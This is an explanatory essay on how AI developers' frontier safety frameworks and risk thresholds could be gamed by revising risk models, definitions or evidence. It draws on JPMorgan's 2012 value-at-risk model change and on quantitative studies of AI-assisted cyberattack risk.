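# Whether AI developers' internal risk thresholds can be gamed by revising the risk model

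## How a risk threshold decides whether a model is released

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems publish policies on severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Each policy sets out which risks the company measures, at what level it acts and what it then does. These policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks, but companies use their own names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The first ones appeared in late 2023, and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies undertook to write one. METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies, compares twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Publication was voluntary at first, but California now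 requires it of large developers.

The company that develops a model usually also writes the policy, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the model passes. It can also revise any of these. If a model is about to fail, the developer can get it released either by making it safer or by changing the rule or reasoning used to judge it unsafe. Sometimes the rule was wrong and changing it is right. Distinguishing a correction from an evasion requires some knowledge of how these rules work.

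### The parts of a release gate

A release gate is a rule that determines whether a model can proceed, based on its assessed level of risk or capability. For example, a hypothetical developer might want to sell access to a new model that is good at breaking into computer networks.

Testers first give the model 20 simulated company networks, and it breaks into 12 of them without human help. The score depends heavily on how they test, since a model trained to refuse harmful requests may score low only because it refuses to try. In the passages METR quotes, OpenAI says it tests a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds and equips it with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Even then, the company treats the score as a lower bound on what attackers might get out of the model.

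A score says little about danger until someone interprets it. For that the developer needs a risk model: the chain of assumptions, evidence and calculation that turns facts about an AI system into a judgement of how much harm it could cause. The invented developer assumes that criminal groups attempt 200 attacks of this kind a year and succeed in 5% of them. Its experts judge that a model able to break into half the test networks would raise the success rate to 8%. Three percentage points on 200 attempts makes six more successful attacks a year. (A fuller risk model would multiply the probability of each possible event by its damage and add up the results, which gives the expected harm.)

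Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose building real risk models in much this way, by splitting the path from model to harm into steps and asking experts to estimate each one. In their example, experts answer a Delphi survey, which is held in repeated rounds, to determine which cybersecurity task an AI model would have to be able to do to raise a crime group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points.

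The developer then sets a threshold. Suppose it will accept at most five extra attacks a year. Six is too many, so its framework classes any model that breaks into at least half of the test networks as "High". High is a risk band, the range between two thresholds in which a developer places a system. Microsoft has four bands, from low to critical, and OpenAI cut its own to two in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones.

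Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model in the High band until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model in the Critical band also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Developers therefore often have two judgements to make. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, uses "enabling capability threshold" for the point at which a model's abilities could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards, and "acceptable deployment threshold" for the point at which safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The invented developer does not release a High model until outside testers have tried and failed to get round its safeguards.

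Campos and colleagues point out that the accepted level of risk, the capability score that triggers action and the required strength of the safeguards are linked. Any two determine the third. The risk model defines this relationship, so a revised risk model can make weaker safeguards look sufficient without any change in the accepted level of risk.

The last step is deciding whether to release the model, and OpenAI, Cohere and the Korean internet company Naver all make that decision internally. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist. At Naver, the board or its risk committee makes it.

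### Why developers mostly use capability thresholds

The hypothetical developer has two limits. The first is a risk threshold, which is a level of estimated harm, based on likelihood and severity, above which a developer says it must act. In this example, it is five extra attacks a year. The second is a capability threshold, which is a specified ability that stands in for a level of risk and triggers required safeguards. In this example, it is breaking into half of the test networks.

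Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American rule for aircraft, under which a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For nuclear plants in Britain, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

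AI developers mostly publish the capability threshold alone, because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably and measuring what a model can do involves much less guesswork. There are few past incidents to count, so risk estimates rest on modelling and expert opinion. The worst outcomes are rare, and rare events are hard to estimate in any field. The information needed is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that risk estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, and that where numbers exist, they often come from asking experts.

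A model that has the ability described in a threshold could cause harm, but the threshold doesn't specify how likely that harm is. Koessler and colleagues think this can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that safeguards are also harder to justify and calibrate when they aren't based on a concrete harm scenario. For instance, Microsoft's High band for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depends partly on whether a model gives an expert "meaningful uplift", or extra ability to cause harm, but that phrase doesn't specify how many attacks a year to expect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no risk modelling to show that the safeguards Microsoft pairs with each capability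 level keep the risk acceptable.

As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. The invented developer did this when it turned its risk threshold of "five attacks" into a capability threshold of "half of the networks".

Their paper also describes the central difficulty with any such rule. A company that estimates a risk before deciding what level is acceptable has strong reasons to accept the result. Fixing the limit in advance removes that choice but gives the company a reason to skew the estimate instead. Because risk estimation is uncertain and partly subjective, the company can produce the figure it wants and make it look plausible. Capability thresholds reduce this problem but don't remove it, since somebody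 still has to choose which ability counts as dangerous. One remedy the paper suggests is to have separate assessors each estimate a single stage of a biological attack, from the idea through acquisition to release, which makes it harder for any one of them to steer the total.

### Static and marginal baselines

When a danger already exists, as with cyberattacks, a threshold usually measures how much a model increases it over a baseline. A static baseline is the world at a fixed date. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical threats, for example, uses the tools available in 2021. A marginal baseline is what people can already do today, including with other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum criticizes both. A static baseline ignores changes in the world and can put a careful developer at a disadvantage when others release models with weaker safeguards. A marginal baseline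 allows "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one even though none exceeds the threshold. For example, if the limit is five additional successful attacks a year and ten models in turn each add four, every model stays under the limit, but together they add forty attacks a year.

The abstract of *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contains the same warning about baselines that include existing AI models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) also describes a faster route, in which the least responsible company sets the baseline for the whole industry and the others lower their safeguards to match, as several of their policies allow. Under a marginal baseline, a model that fails today can pass next month because a rival has released a model, even if its own developer has revised nothing.

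### Five places where a revision changes the outcome

The hypothetical model is in the High band, so its developer cannot yet sell it. Changing any one of five things would let the developer release the model without modifying it.

The developer can change which test evidence it admits. Engineers look again at the 20 networks and conclude that eight of them lack the defences real companies have. The model had broken into seven of those eight. Excluding all eight lowers its score from 12 out of 20 to 5 out of 12, which is under half.

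The developer can instead change the risk model, either by revising a number or by altering its structure. If the developer now estimates that criminals attempt 150 attacks a year instead of 200, the six extra successes become 4.5. If it keeps the 200 but adds a step in which defenders stop three in ten of the extra attacks before they do damage, the six become 4.2. Both figures are under the limit of five, so either change gives the developer grounds for raising the capability threshold above the model's score of 60%. Outsiders who read only the framework would see the new threshold and might never learn of the assumption behind it.

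A developer can also get a model released by changing the threshold's definition. Suppose the threshold is "breaks into company networks" and the developer adds "with security staff on duty around the clock". The simulated networks had no such staff, so the old result no longer counts. Changing a definition can affect the outcome even when the motive is administrative. Koessler and colleagues report that the American space industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch risks (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). To simplify licensing, it moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which hardly changed the total. But a launch with a toxic risk of 50 in a million and 10 in a million for each of the others would have failed under the separate limits, and it passes under the combined one with a total of 70. Time limits matter too,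 because a threshold that counts only harm within twelve months excludes a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

The developer also has to decide whether the framework covers the model at all. The invented framework applies to "new models", but the developer ships this one as an update to an older product, so someone must judge whether it counts as new. Real policies also require such judgements. Google DeepMind's, as METR quotes it, calls for a further assessment of a later version if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and someone at the company has to decide what is meaningful. OpenAI has two policies, and the scope of its Frontier Governance Framework depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training, while that of its Preparedness Framework does not. The two may also define catastrophic risk differently.

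Lastly, the developer can change what a rating requires. Previously, the developer could not release a model rated High until outside testers had tried and failed to get around its safeguards. Under the new text, the model is still rated High, but the rating no longer delays its release. The developer must instead publish a testing plan within 90 days of release.

Some of these revisions are easier for outsiders to detect than others. Anyone can spot a weaker consequence by comparing two versions of the published policy. But a developer can change which evidence it admits without changing the policy's text, and it can do the same with a change to the risk model if it applies that change case by case. Ziosi and colleagues note that, to reduce their regulatory burden, companies may game the thresholds and definitions used to classify AI systems. Gaming is easier for a developer working under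 its own framework, because the developer also wrote the classes.

### Gaming by revision

Gaming by revision means changing a risk model, threshold, scope or consequence to get a preferred result, not because of evidence that the old version was wrong. Discarding test results to get a preferred result also counts.

A ban on revisions would stop this, but it would be a bad rule because early risk models are wrong in both directions. The invented developer's figure of 200 attempted attacks a year is little better than a guess, and the truth might be 100 or 600. At 600, the same three percentage points mean eighteen extra attacks a year, and a ban would lock in a threshold that is far too lenient. In a realistic case from Campos and colleagues, a risk model might assume that an AI system helps with biological weapons only through what it learned in training. Testers then find that a system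 able to take in very long documents can pick up the missing knowledge while it is in use, so the assessment has to become more cautious. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates, and some updates add levels. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a new version of its framework in September 2025 and added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain risk domains in April 2026.

Gaming is hard to identify because each revision can be a genuine correction. A risk model might have ten mistakes, five that overstate the danger and five that understate it. If the developer looks for mistakes only when an AI model exceeds the threshold, it will tend to find the five that overstate the danger. Each fix corrects a real mistake, but together the fixes lower the risk estimate.

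Outsiders can ask about the circumstances of a change, but they cannot observe the company's motives, which its own staff may be unsure of. Four questions about the circumstances are especially useful.

A reason for rejecting a test is weak if it came up only because the model failed and applies only to the tests the model failed. The engineers who rejected eight networks as unrealistic have a good reason if they held the other twelve to the same standard and would have rejected the eight even after a low score.

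Koessler and colleagues see fixing thresholds in advance as protection against developers changing them after they know the result. But the timing of a change is only partial evidence of whether it was honest. Some late changes are honest, since testers often discover a faulty test because a score looks odd. An early change is also weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because developers can forecast a model's abilities from smaller models and may have a fair idea of the result before the final tests begin.

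The hypothetical developer could disclose the old version's result by publishing both scores, 12 out of 20 and 5 out of 12, with its reason for preferring the second. Readers would then see that the revision decided the release. This kind of disclosure takes little extra work, since the developer has already run the tests, and refusing it is hard to justify unless the details would help an attacker.

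One check on a revision is approval by someone without a stake in the release, but in the policies that METR compared in December 2025, approval mostly stayed inside the company. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer reviewed updates to its framework. At G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, a governance board of company officers proposed changes and the executive leadership committee approved them. Anthropic's board approved changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. Magic, a small developer of coding models, required its board to take input from external advisers. Insiders know the model best but also have the most to gain from its release, which is why Campos and colleagues want an audit function protected from coworkers' pressure. Even an independent approver needs to know what the old version would have decided to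 judge whether a revision is a correction.

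## JPMorgan's change of risk model in January 2012

Unlike most AI developers, banks estimate their trading risk in dollars every day and compare it with a written limit, so it is possible to measure how much a revised model changed the result. In January 2012 a unit of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, exceeded such a limit and got back under it two weeks later by changing the model that produced the estimate. The unit then added heavily to its positions and lost at least $6.2 billion. The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose staff collected nearly 90,000 documents and reviewed over 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. Four former employees in London who played central parts declined to be interviewed, so their side comes from emails, recordings and the bank's notes.

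JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies keep paying their debts. The bank called these holdings the Synthetic Credit Portfolio and described them as insurance against a wave of defaults. During 2011, the net amount of debt the contracts covered grew from $4 billion to $51 billion.

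Value at risk, or VaR, uses past market movements to estimate a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a fixed period. A one-day VaR of $95 million at 95% confidence means that, if markets keep behaving as they did over the past year, the bank can expect to lose more than $95 million on about five trading days in a hundred. The Chief Investment Office had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had a limit of $125 million.

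### From the breach to the new model

On 9 January the office's VaR was $88 million and the bank's was $123 million. The traders had been buying protection against defaults by riskier companies, and on 16 January their purchases pushed both figures over their limits. The bank's figure stayed over its limit for four days. Notices of the breach went to Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the rest of the bank's operating committee.

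On 20 January Irvin Goldman, the office's chief risk officer, asked his staff what had caused the breach and when it would end. Keith Stephan, the risk manager in London who had designed the existing model, replied that a new one was in the late stages of approval. He expected it to cut the portfolio's VaR from about $96 million to about $70 million. Goldman then told John Hogan, the bank's chief risk officer, that the traders were also taking offsetting positions, but that the new model was the most important remedy. He forecast a 44% reduction, to $57 million. The Senate subcommittee could not identify any significant step to reduce the VaR other than the change of model.

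The new model was not ready, so the bank raised the limit while it waited. On 23 January Dimon and Hogan approved a temporary bank-wide limit of $140 million until the end of the month. The email asking for their approval mentioned the new model and the 44% reduction. Dimon later said he normally made such decisions in seconds on his risk managers' recommendation, and that he could not recall the details of this one. Ina Drew, who ran the Chief Investment Office, approved a temporary limit of $105 million for her own unit, and by 27 January the traders had exceeded that too. Stephan wrote that day that he expected the new model to be approved on Monday and that "limit issues" should then cease.

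The bank approved the new model on Monday 30 January and applied it to the previous Friday's figures. For the same positions that day, the old model put the office's VaR at $132 million and the new one at $66 million. The bank's total VaR fell by $53 million to $108 million, which was under its ordinary limit.

### The old limit under the new model

The bank did not adopt a recommendation, made when the model changed, to cut the office's VaR limit from $95 million to $70 million. The office's VaR was $66 million, so it had $29 million of room under the existing limit instead of the $4 million it would have had under the lower one. Drew explained that "everything can't happen at once". The bank said it was already reviewing all of the office's limits and that the VaR limit was due for review in March.

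Whether JPMorgan should have changed the $95 million limit depends on how managers had chosen it. If they chose it because they could bear losses of about that size, it should stay the same when the estimates improve. If they based it on what the old model usually reported, it represented a certain amount of trading, and keeping it roughly doubled the trading allowed. Dimon told the subcommittee that the bank should have discussed the question. The examiner in charge of JPMorgan at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), its main regulator, said he would have expected the bank to recalibrate the limit.

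The traders used the extra room under the VaR limit to take larger positions. Bruno Iksil, the head trader, known as the "London Whale" for his huge positions, later wrote that the need to reduce VaR had kept him from betting as heavily as he wanted on companies staying solvent. The day after the new model was approved, he told his supervisor that he had set the portfolio up for that bet. By the end of March the portfolio had reached $157 billion, about three times its size at the end of 2011. The office did not exceed its VaR limit again while the new model was in use. On 6 April its VaR was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million, about twice the limit, under the old one. Dimon told Congress that the new model had allowed the traders to take more risk and had contributed to what happened.

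By the end of March the portfolio had lost $719 million on the bank's internal figures, and on 10 April it recorded a one-day loss of $415 million, about six times the new model's VaR and more than twice the old model's. One loss above VaR proves little, since losses should exceed a 95% VaR about once a month, but the new model's designer told the subcommittee that a loss of that size meant the model was wrong. The loss is an imperfect test of the model, because the traders had been valuing their contracts at favourable prices to hide losses, and some of the $415 million may have built up earlier.

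On 10 May JPMorgan announced losses of about $2 billion and went back to the old model. It restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The losses reached $4.4 billion by the end of June and at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

### What was wrong with the new model

Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the office's traders, designed the model. He had never built a VaR model before. He wrote it in about two months in late 2011 for Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the portfolio's trading, and said he felt rushed. After the model's approval, he also ran it. He never got the money for a database that would feed in the trades automatically, so each trading day he entered data by hand into several spreadsheets, which often took hours. JPMorgan's own task force, whose January 2013 report the subcommittee quotes at length, found that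 controls on these spreadsheets were weak and that the formulas changed frequently.

One formula, meant to measure how far a rate had moved, mistakenly divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 90 to 110, the change is 20 and the average is 100, so the rate has moved by 20%. Dividing by the sum, 200, gives 10%. The task force concluded that the error probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR. The model also included a component that the bank's reviewers had never tested or approved.

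JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months and examined any differences, which might have exposed the problem. This time it did not. According to the task force, the Model Review Group, the team in the risk division that approved models, didn't compare the two sets of results at all. It also did little back-testing (checking a model's past predictions against what happened), because the office lacked the data. The group noticed that the spreadsheet process was "error prone" and asked for plans to fix it, but nobody set a completion date and the office never finished the work.

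In his write-up of the method, Hagan had predicted higher VaR figures. He later said that in practice they were generally about 20% lower, and that he didn't know exactly why because he had never fully understood the old model. When the subcommittee's staff told him that the figure had halved on the first day, he said he was very surprised. JPMorgan had reason enough to hold the model back until somebody could explain why the results were so far from what its designer had expected.

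The subcommittee also says that the bank should have obtained the OCC's approval and didn't. The requirement covered models used to calculate regulatory capital, the money a bank must hold against losses, but not models used only for internal risk management. JPMorgan used VaR in its capital calculations as well as its internal limits. The bank had sent the OCC copies of internal emails about the change, including the expected 44% reduction, and the OCC asked no questions. In November 2012 the OCC told JPMorgan that several of its VaR models had lacked proper internal review and that others had lacked the required regulatory approval.

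### Correction or evasion

JPMorgan said it had tried to improve a model and had done it badly. The office's analysts and traders had argued since 2011, with some evidence, that the existing models overstated their risk. Losses should exceed a 95% VaR on 12 or 13 days a year, but Hagan said the bank's losses had not done so once in the previous year. That is a poor back-test result for the old model, but it doesn't show that a figure half as large was right. The bank also said it wanted to comply early with new international capital rules.

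When an analyst asked in May why the bank had changed the model, Dimon said that it was constantly updating its models to make them better. MSCI, a supplier of risk models, said that any other answer would have been more concerning, since models have to change as markets do. It added that the new model may have given the office bad incentives, because the traders ended up increasing a risk that the model did not capture. JPMorgan adopted another model in September 2012, which lowered the office's average VaR by $17 million. *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), a news report reposted by Better Markets, counted at least four models for this portfolio since January 2012. The subcommittee saw the September change as part of a pattern of lowering VaR by changing models. Frequent revision alone is weak evidence of that, and the bank gave an ordinary reason for the 2013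 change, which was consistency with how it measured similar products elsewhere.

JPMorgan's task force put much of the blame on implementation, as GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reported. The task force was not independent, since Michael Cavanagh, a member of the bank's operating committee, led it. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, noted that the task force said its views on Dimon matched his own conclusions about himself. Even so, the task force reported some evidence that pressure had sped up the Model Review Group's work and might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws.

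The subcommittee concluded that a key motive for the new model was to produce lower figures. Its best evidence is an email that Martin-Artajo sent to Drew on 22 December 2011, more than three weeks before the breach. JPMorgan had told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital a bank must hold. Martin-Artajo proposed a cut of $13 billion, of which $7 billion would come from changing models and only $2 billion from reducing the portfolio. Every model change he listed lowered the total, and the new VaR model accounted for $500 million of the cut. In January, after the breach, he told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

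Both accounts can be true. The subcommittee acknowledges that people who believe a model overstates their risk can want both a lower figure and a more accurate one. Motive is therefore a poor guide here, and the four questions about the circumstances of a revision are more useful.

The reason for the change was fairly sound. It predated the breach and rested partly on a comparison with real losses, but it was weakened because the traders were looking for errors in only one direction.

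Hagan had started work on the new model months before the breach, although the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* describes the model as a response to it. The breach affected how quickly the bank adopted the model. On 27 January staff agreed to start using it if the January tests looked all right, whether or not the review was finished.

JPMorgan told its senior managers about the new model's effect but did not tell investors. The managers received the 44% forecast several times, and a slide for a February meeting listed the new method as one reason VaR had fallen. On 13 April, a week after the press exposed the trades, the bank published a first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office, only $3 million more than the quarter before, without mentioning a new model. Anyone comparing the two figures would have thought that the risk had hardly changed. Publishing the old model's figure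 as well would have shown that it had roughly doubled. By August, the Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* had recorded concerns that the disclosure was inadequate.

The Model Review Group did not work for the traders, but it approved the new model without comparing its results with the old model's. The office's own risk managers, who should have enforced the limit, were among those asking for the change.

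Developing a new model was defensible, but JPMorgan gamed the limit by revision when it adopted the model in the last days of January, unfinished and with the old limit left in place, because of the result it would produce. Even with the spreadsheet error fixed, if an accurate model had given lower figures, the traders could have added positions until the figure reached $95 million again.

### A second measure that stayed the same

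JPMorgan did not change the model behind another measure of the portfolio's risk, the Comprehensive Risk Measure. This measure estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. The estimate rose from about $2 billion on 4 January to $6.3 billion on 22 February. Peter Weiland, the office's head of market risk, said the new results looked like "garbage", and later said he meant unreliable. C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who ran the bank's model development group, replied that his team had not changed the model. He attributed the latest rise, of about $3 billion, to the $33 billion of positions the traders had added.

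Hagan first objected on technical grounds, calling it "madness" to trust the model's estimates of one-in-a-thousand events, which is a fair worry about any such estimate. The bank applied this measure to some of the portfolio's positions and a different one to the rest, depending mainly on the type of trade. After a meeting in which the bank's analysts defended the model, Hagan proposed dividing the positions in whatever way gave the lowest capital charge, and described the division as "a matter of labeling". Unlike his first objection, this proposal made no claim about the risk. It would have changed only which positions each measure covered.

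The estimate of $6.3 billion was close to the eventual loss of $6.2 billion, but partly by luck, because it used the positions held on 22 February and the traders bought many more in March. The office received the results at the beginning of March, which the subcommittee considered early enough to prevent the enormous purchases in the second half of the month.

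## How far a calculated risk estimate can move

JPMorgan's old and new VaR models gave figures that differed by a factor of two for the same positions, even though both had plentiful market price data. There is much less data for estimating the harm an AI system might cause. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead of calculating that harm, so the best evidence of how far such an estimate can move comes from models of AI-assisted cyberattacks published by outside researchers.

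### A six-step method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) adapts techniques that the nuclear industry and others use where accident data are scarce. The method is meant to turn a test score into a claim about harm, such as 90% confidence that annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

The modellers choose a few scenarios, because they can't model every possible attack. In cybersecurity, their lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, from which they keep a few that are common, plausible and likely to change with AI. They then split each scenario into four factors: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They model the probability of success in the most detail. If an attack needs every stage to succeed, they multiply the stage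 probabilities. If an attacker needs only one of two routes into a network, and each works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 51%.

Third, the modellers estimate these factors for a world without AI, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review. To test one reviewer, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three. Next, the modellers choose a measurable sign of an AI system's abilities, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

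Experts then link the benchmark to the factors, a process known as expert elicitation. They might estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model is to develop a certain kind of malware, if a given coding task is the hardest the AI model can solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The group discusses the answers, then each expert answers again. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and runs them through the risk model, which produces a distribution of annual harm instead of one number.

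The method requires modellers to write their choices down but leaves many of those choices to them. They decide which scenarios represent the rest, how finely to divide an attack and which experts to ask. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues also assign no probability to routes they haven't drawn, which lowers the estimate.

### Nine cyber scenarios and two panels

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measured AI ability with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted covered only one scenario, in which a criminal group uses ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until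 the victim pays) against small and medium-sized companies. That scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give up to 50 sets of estimates, twice.

For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to simulate five experts with invented professional backgrounds and asked it for the same kind of estimate. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

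The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But for amounts, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, their estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies its factors, so three factors that are each 70% lower make the product 97% lower. Overall, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk, in places more than ten times as large. A developer that switched from human to simulated experts to save time could cut its estimate by that much without learning anything new about its AI model.

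The human experts' distribution of total risk had such a long upper tail that the mean was higher than three-quarters of the values. The experts also approached the task differently. One gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, perhaps by overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. On a panel of nine, including or leaving out one person with extreme views could change the mean considerably.

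In two of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of late 2025 appeared to lower expected harm, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The rest of the apparent drop arose because their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which removed the very high values that had raised the baseline's mean. An estimate of expected harm can therefore fall because the estimators express more certainty, even if their best guesses stay the same.

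Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

### From expected harm to a limit

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared their results with a specific limit. They wanted to convert different companies' thresholds into a common unit, expected harm per year. For each type of attack, the formula is:

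expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The calculated risk is the sum of AI's estimated contributions to the risk from each type of attack, multiplied by a release factor that represents how easily attackers can get at the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public API (a connection through which other software sends it requests), 2 if anyone can download it, and far below 1 if only vetted customers have access.

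To calibrate the formula, they started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They divided this among ten types of attack, choosing numbers of attempts, success rates and damages that added up to the total. They then estimated how much damage Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add if anyone could use it through a public API. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. If 60% of those 5,000 extra attempts succeed and cost $4 million each, the added damage is $12 billion. The 60% comes from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten runs. Across all ten types of attack, the estimated added damage is $67.9 billion a year.

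That is 68 times the $1 billion they use for comparison, which comes from California and New York laws defining catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose because California's figure applies to a single incident, while their estimate is a year's total, most of it from small crimes.

Anterola and colleagues call all their parameter values "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting assumptions, and say that nobody should base a release decision on them without independent validation. The table shows how much changing one assumption alters their total.

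| Assumption changed | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None (public API, $500 billion baseline) | $67.9 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Baseline of $1,000 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Defenders' use of AI cancels half of the added phishing and other common crime | $43.1 billion |
| Model completes two network attacks in ten | $55.9 billion |
| Model completes none | $49.9 billion |
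| API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |

With public access, the estimate stays far above $1 billion in every row, so the conclusion that it exceeds $1 billion looks fairly robust. But the estimate hardly depends on the model's measured ability. A model that never completed the network attack would still add $49.9 billion, because the researchers assumed its effect on phishing and other common crime instead of measuring it.

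Whether the model passes depends almost entirely on the release factors, which are also the researchers' own uncited assumptions. Limiting access to vetted customers cuts the estimate more than 200-fold. If each release factor were 3.2 times higher, the estimate for the restricted model would exceed $1 billion too. Anterola and colleagues turn this into a target for auditors: safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API gives them. They don't claim that any existing safeguards do this.

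The paper also contains a second estimate of how often attacks on large companies succeed. Multiplying the stage probabilities in Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the network test. Using the lower figure would cut the estimated harm from the two affected types of attack from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. Anterola and colleagues report the discrepancy as an open question and keep the test figure. They also count only the harm from extra attempts due to AI. If existing attackers' success rates improved by the same amount, the total would rise by more than $95 billion, based on the paper's own inputs for the six most common types of attack.

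The threshold that Anterola and colleagues recommend does not use the dollar figures. A model needs extra safeguards if it completes the network attack at all, because a yes-or-no result is harder to dispute than a number. Developers can still influence this result, since a larger computing budget or more runs make a success more likely. A model that completes 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty. Anterola and colleagues therefore want developers to fix the budget, the number of runs and the software around the model in advance.

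Cybench was rejected as an indicator because leading models already solved about 93% of it, up from 55% when Murray and colleagues ran their simulations nine months earlier. A developer whose risk model depended on Cybench would have had a legitimate need to revise the model within a year, and could have changed other assumptions at the same time.

### An invented example

A small revision to a risk model can change a release decision, as an invented example helps show. Suppose a developer will not release a model that would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. It expects 10,000 attempted attacks a year. Each attack must get through five stages, with a 50% chance of success at each, and a successful attack causes $5 million of harm. The developer therefore expects about 312 successful attacks and $1.56 billion of harm a year, so it holds the model back.

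The developer asks its experts to reconsider, and they lower the value for each stage from 0.5 to 0.45. The risk estimate falls to $0.92 billion and the model passes. Any value below about 0.457 would have been enough. The experts have little evidence for preferring 0.45 to 0.5. If they had raised the value to 0.55 instead, the estimate would have been $2.52 billion.

Alternatively, the developer keeps the stages at 0.5 and adds a release factor of 0.6, arguing that identity checks will prevent four in ten attacks. The estimate is then $0.94 billion. This lower figure is correct if the checks make the release that much safer, but if nobody has tested them, the 0.6 is only a guess, even though it brings the estimate below the threshold.

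The developer could also switch to a marginal baseline and subtract the $0.7 billion of harm it attributes to rival models already on the market, which leaves $0.86 billion. This changes which harm counts toward the limit, but not the predicted number of attacks. The subtraction makes sense if the same criminals would otherwise use a rival's model, but it can lead to risk creep.

A developer that combines these revisions has to apply them consistently. The $0.7 billion for rival models came from the same calculation with stage probabilities of 0.5. If the experts now prefer 0.45, the rivals' share should also fall, to $0.41 billion, leaving $0.51 billion for the new model. A developer that revised only the total would report $0.22 billion. An outsider with the inputs can catch this error without knowing which stage probability is right.

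### Mean, median or chance of exceeding the limit

A single number also doesn't show how uncertain the developer is. Suppose that after more work its estimate has a median of $0.8 billion, with a 90% interval from $0.08 billion to $8 billion. If the distribution is lognormal (the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve), the chance that the harm exceeds $1 billion is 44%, and the mean is about $2.1 billion because a small chance of very large harm raises it.

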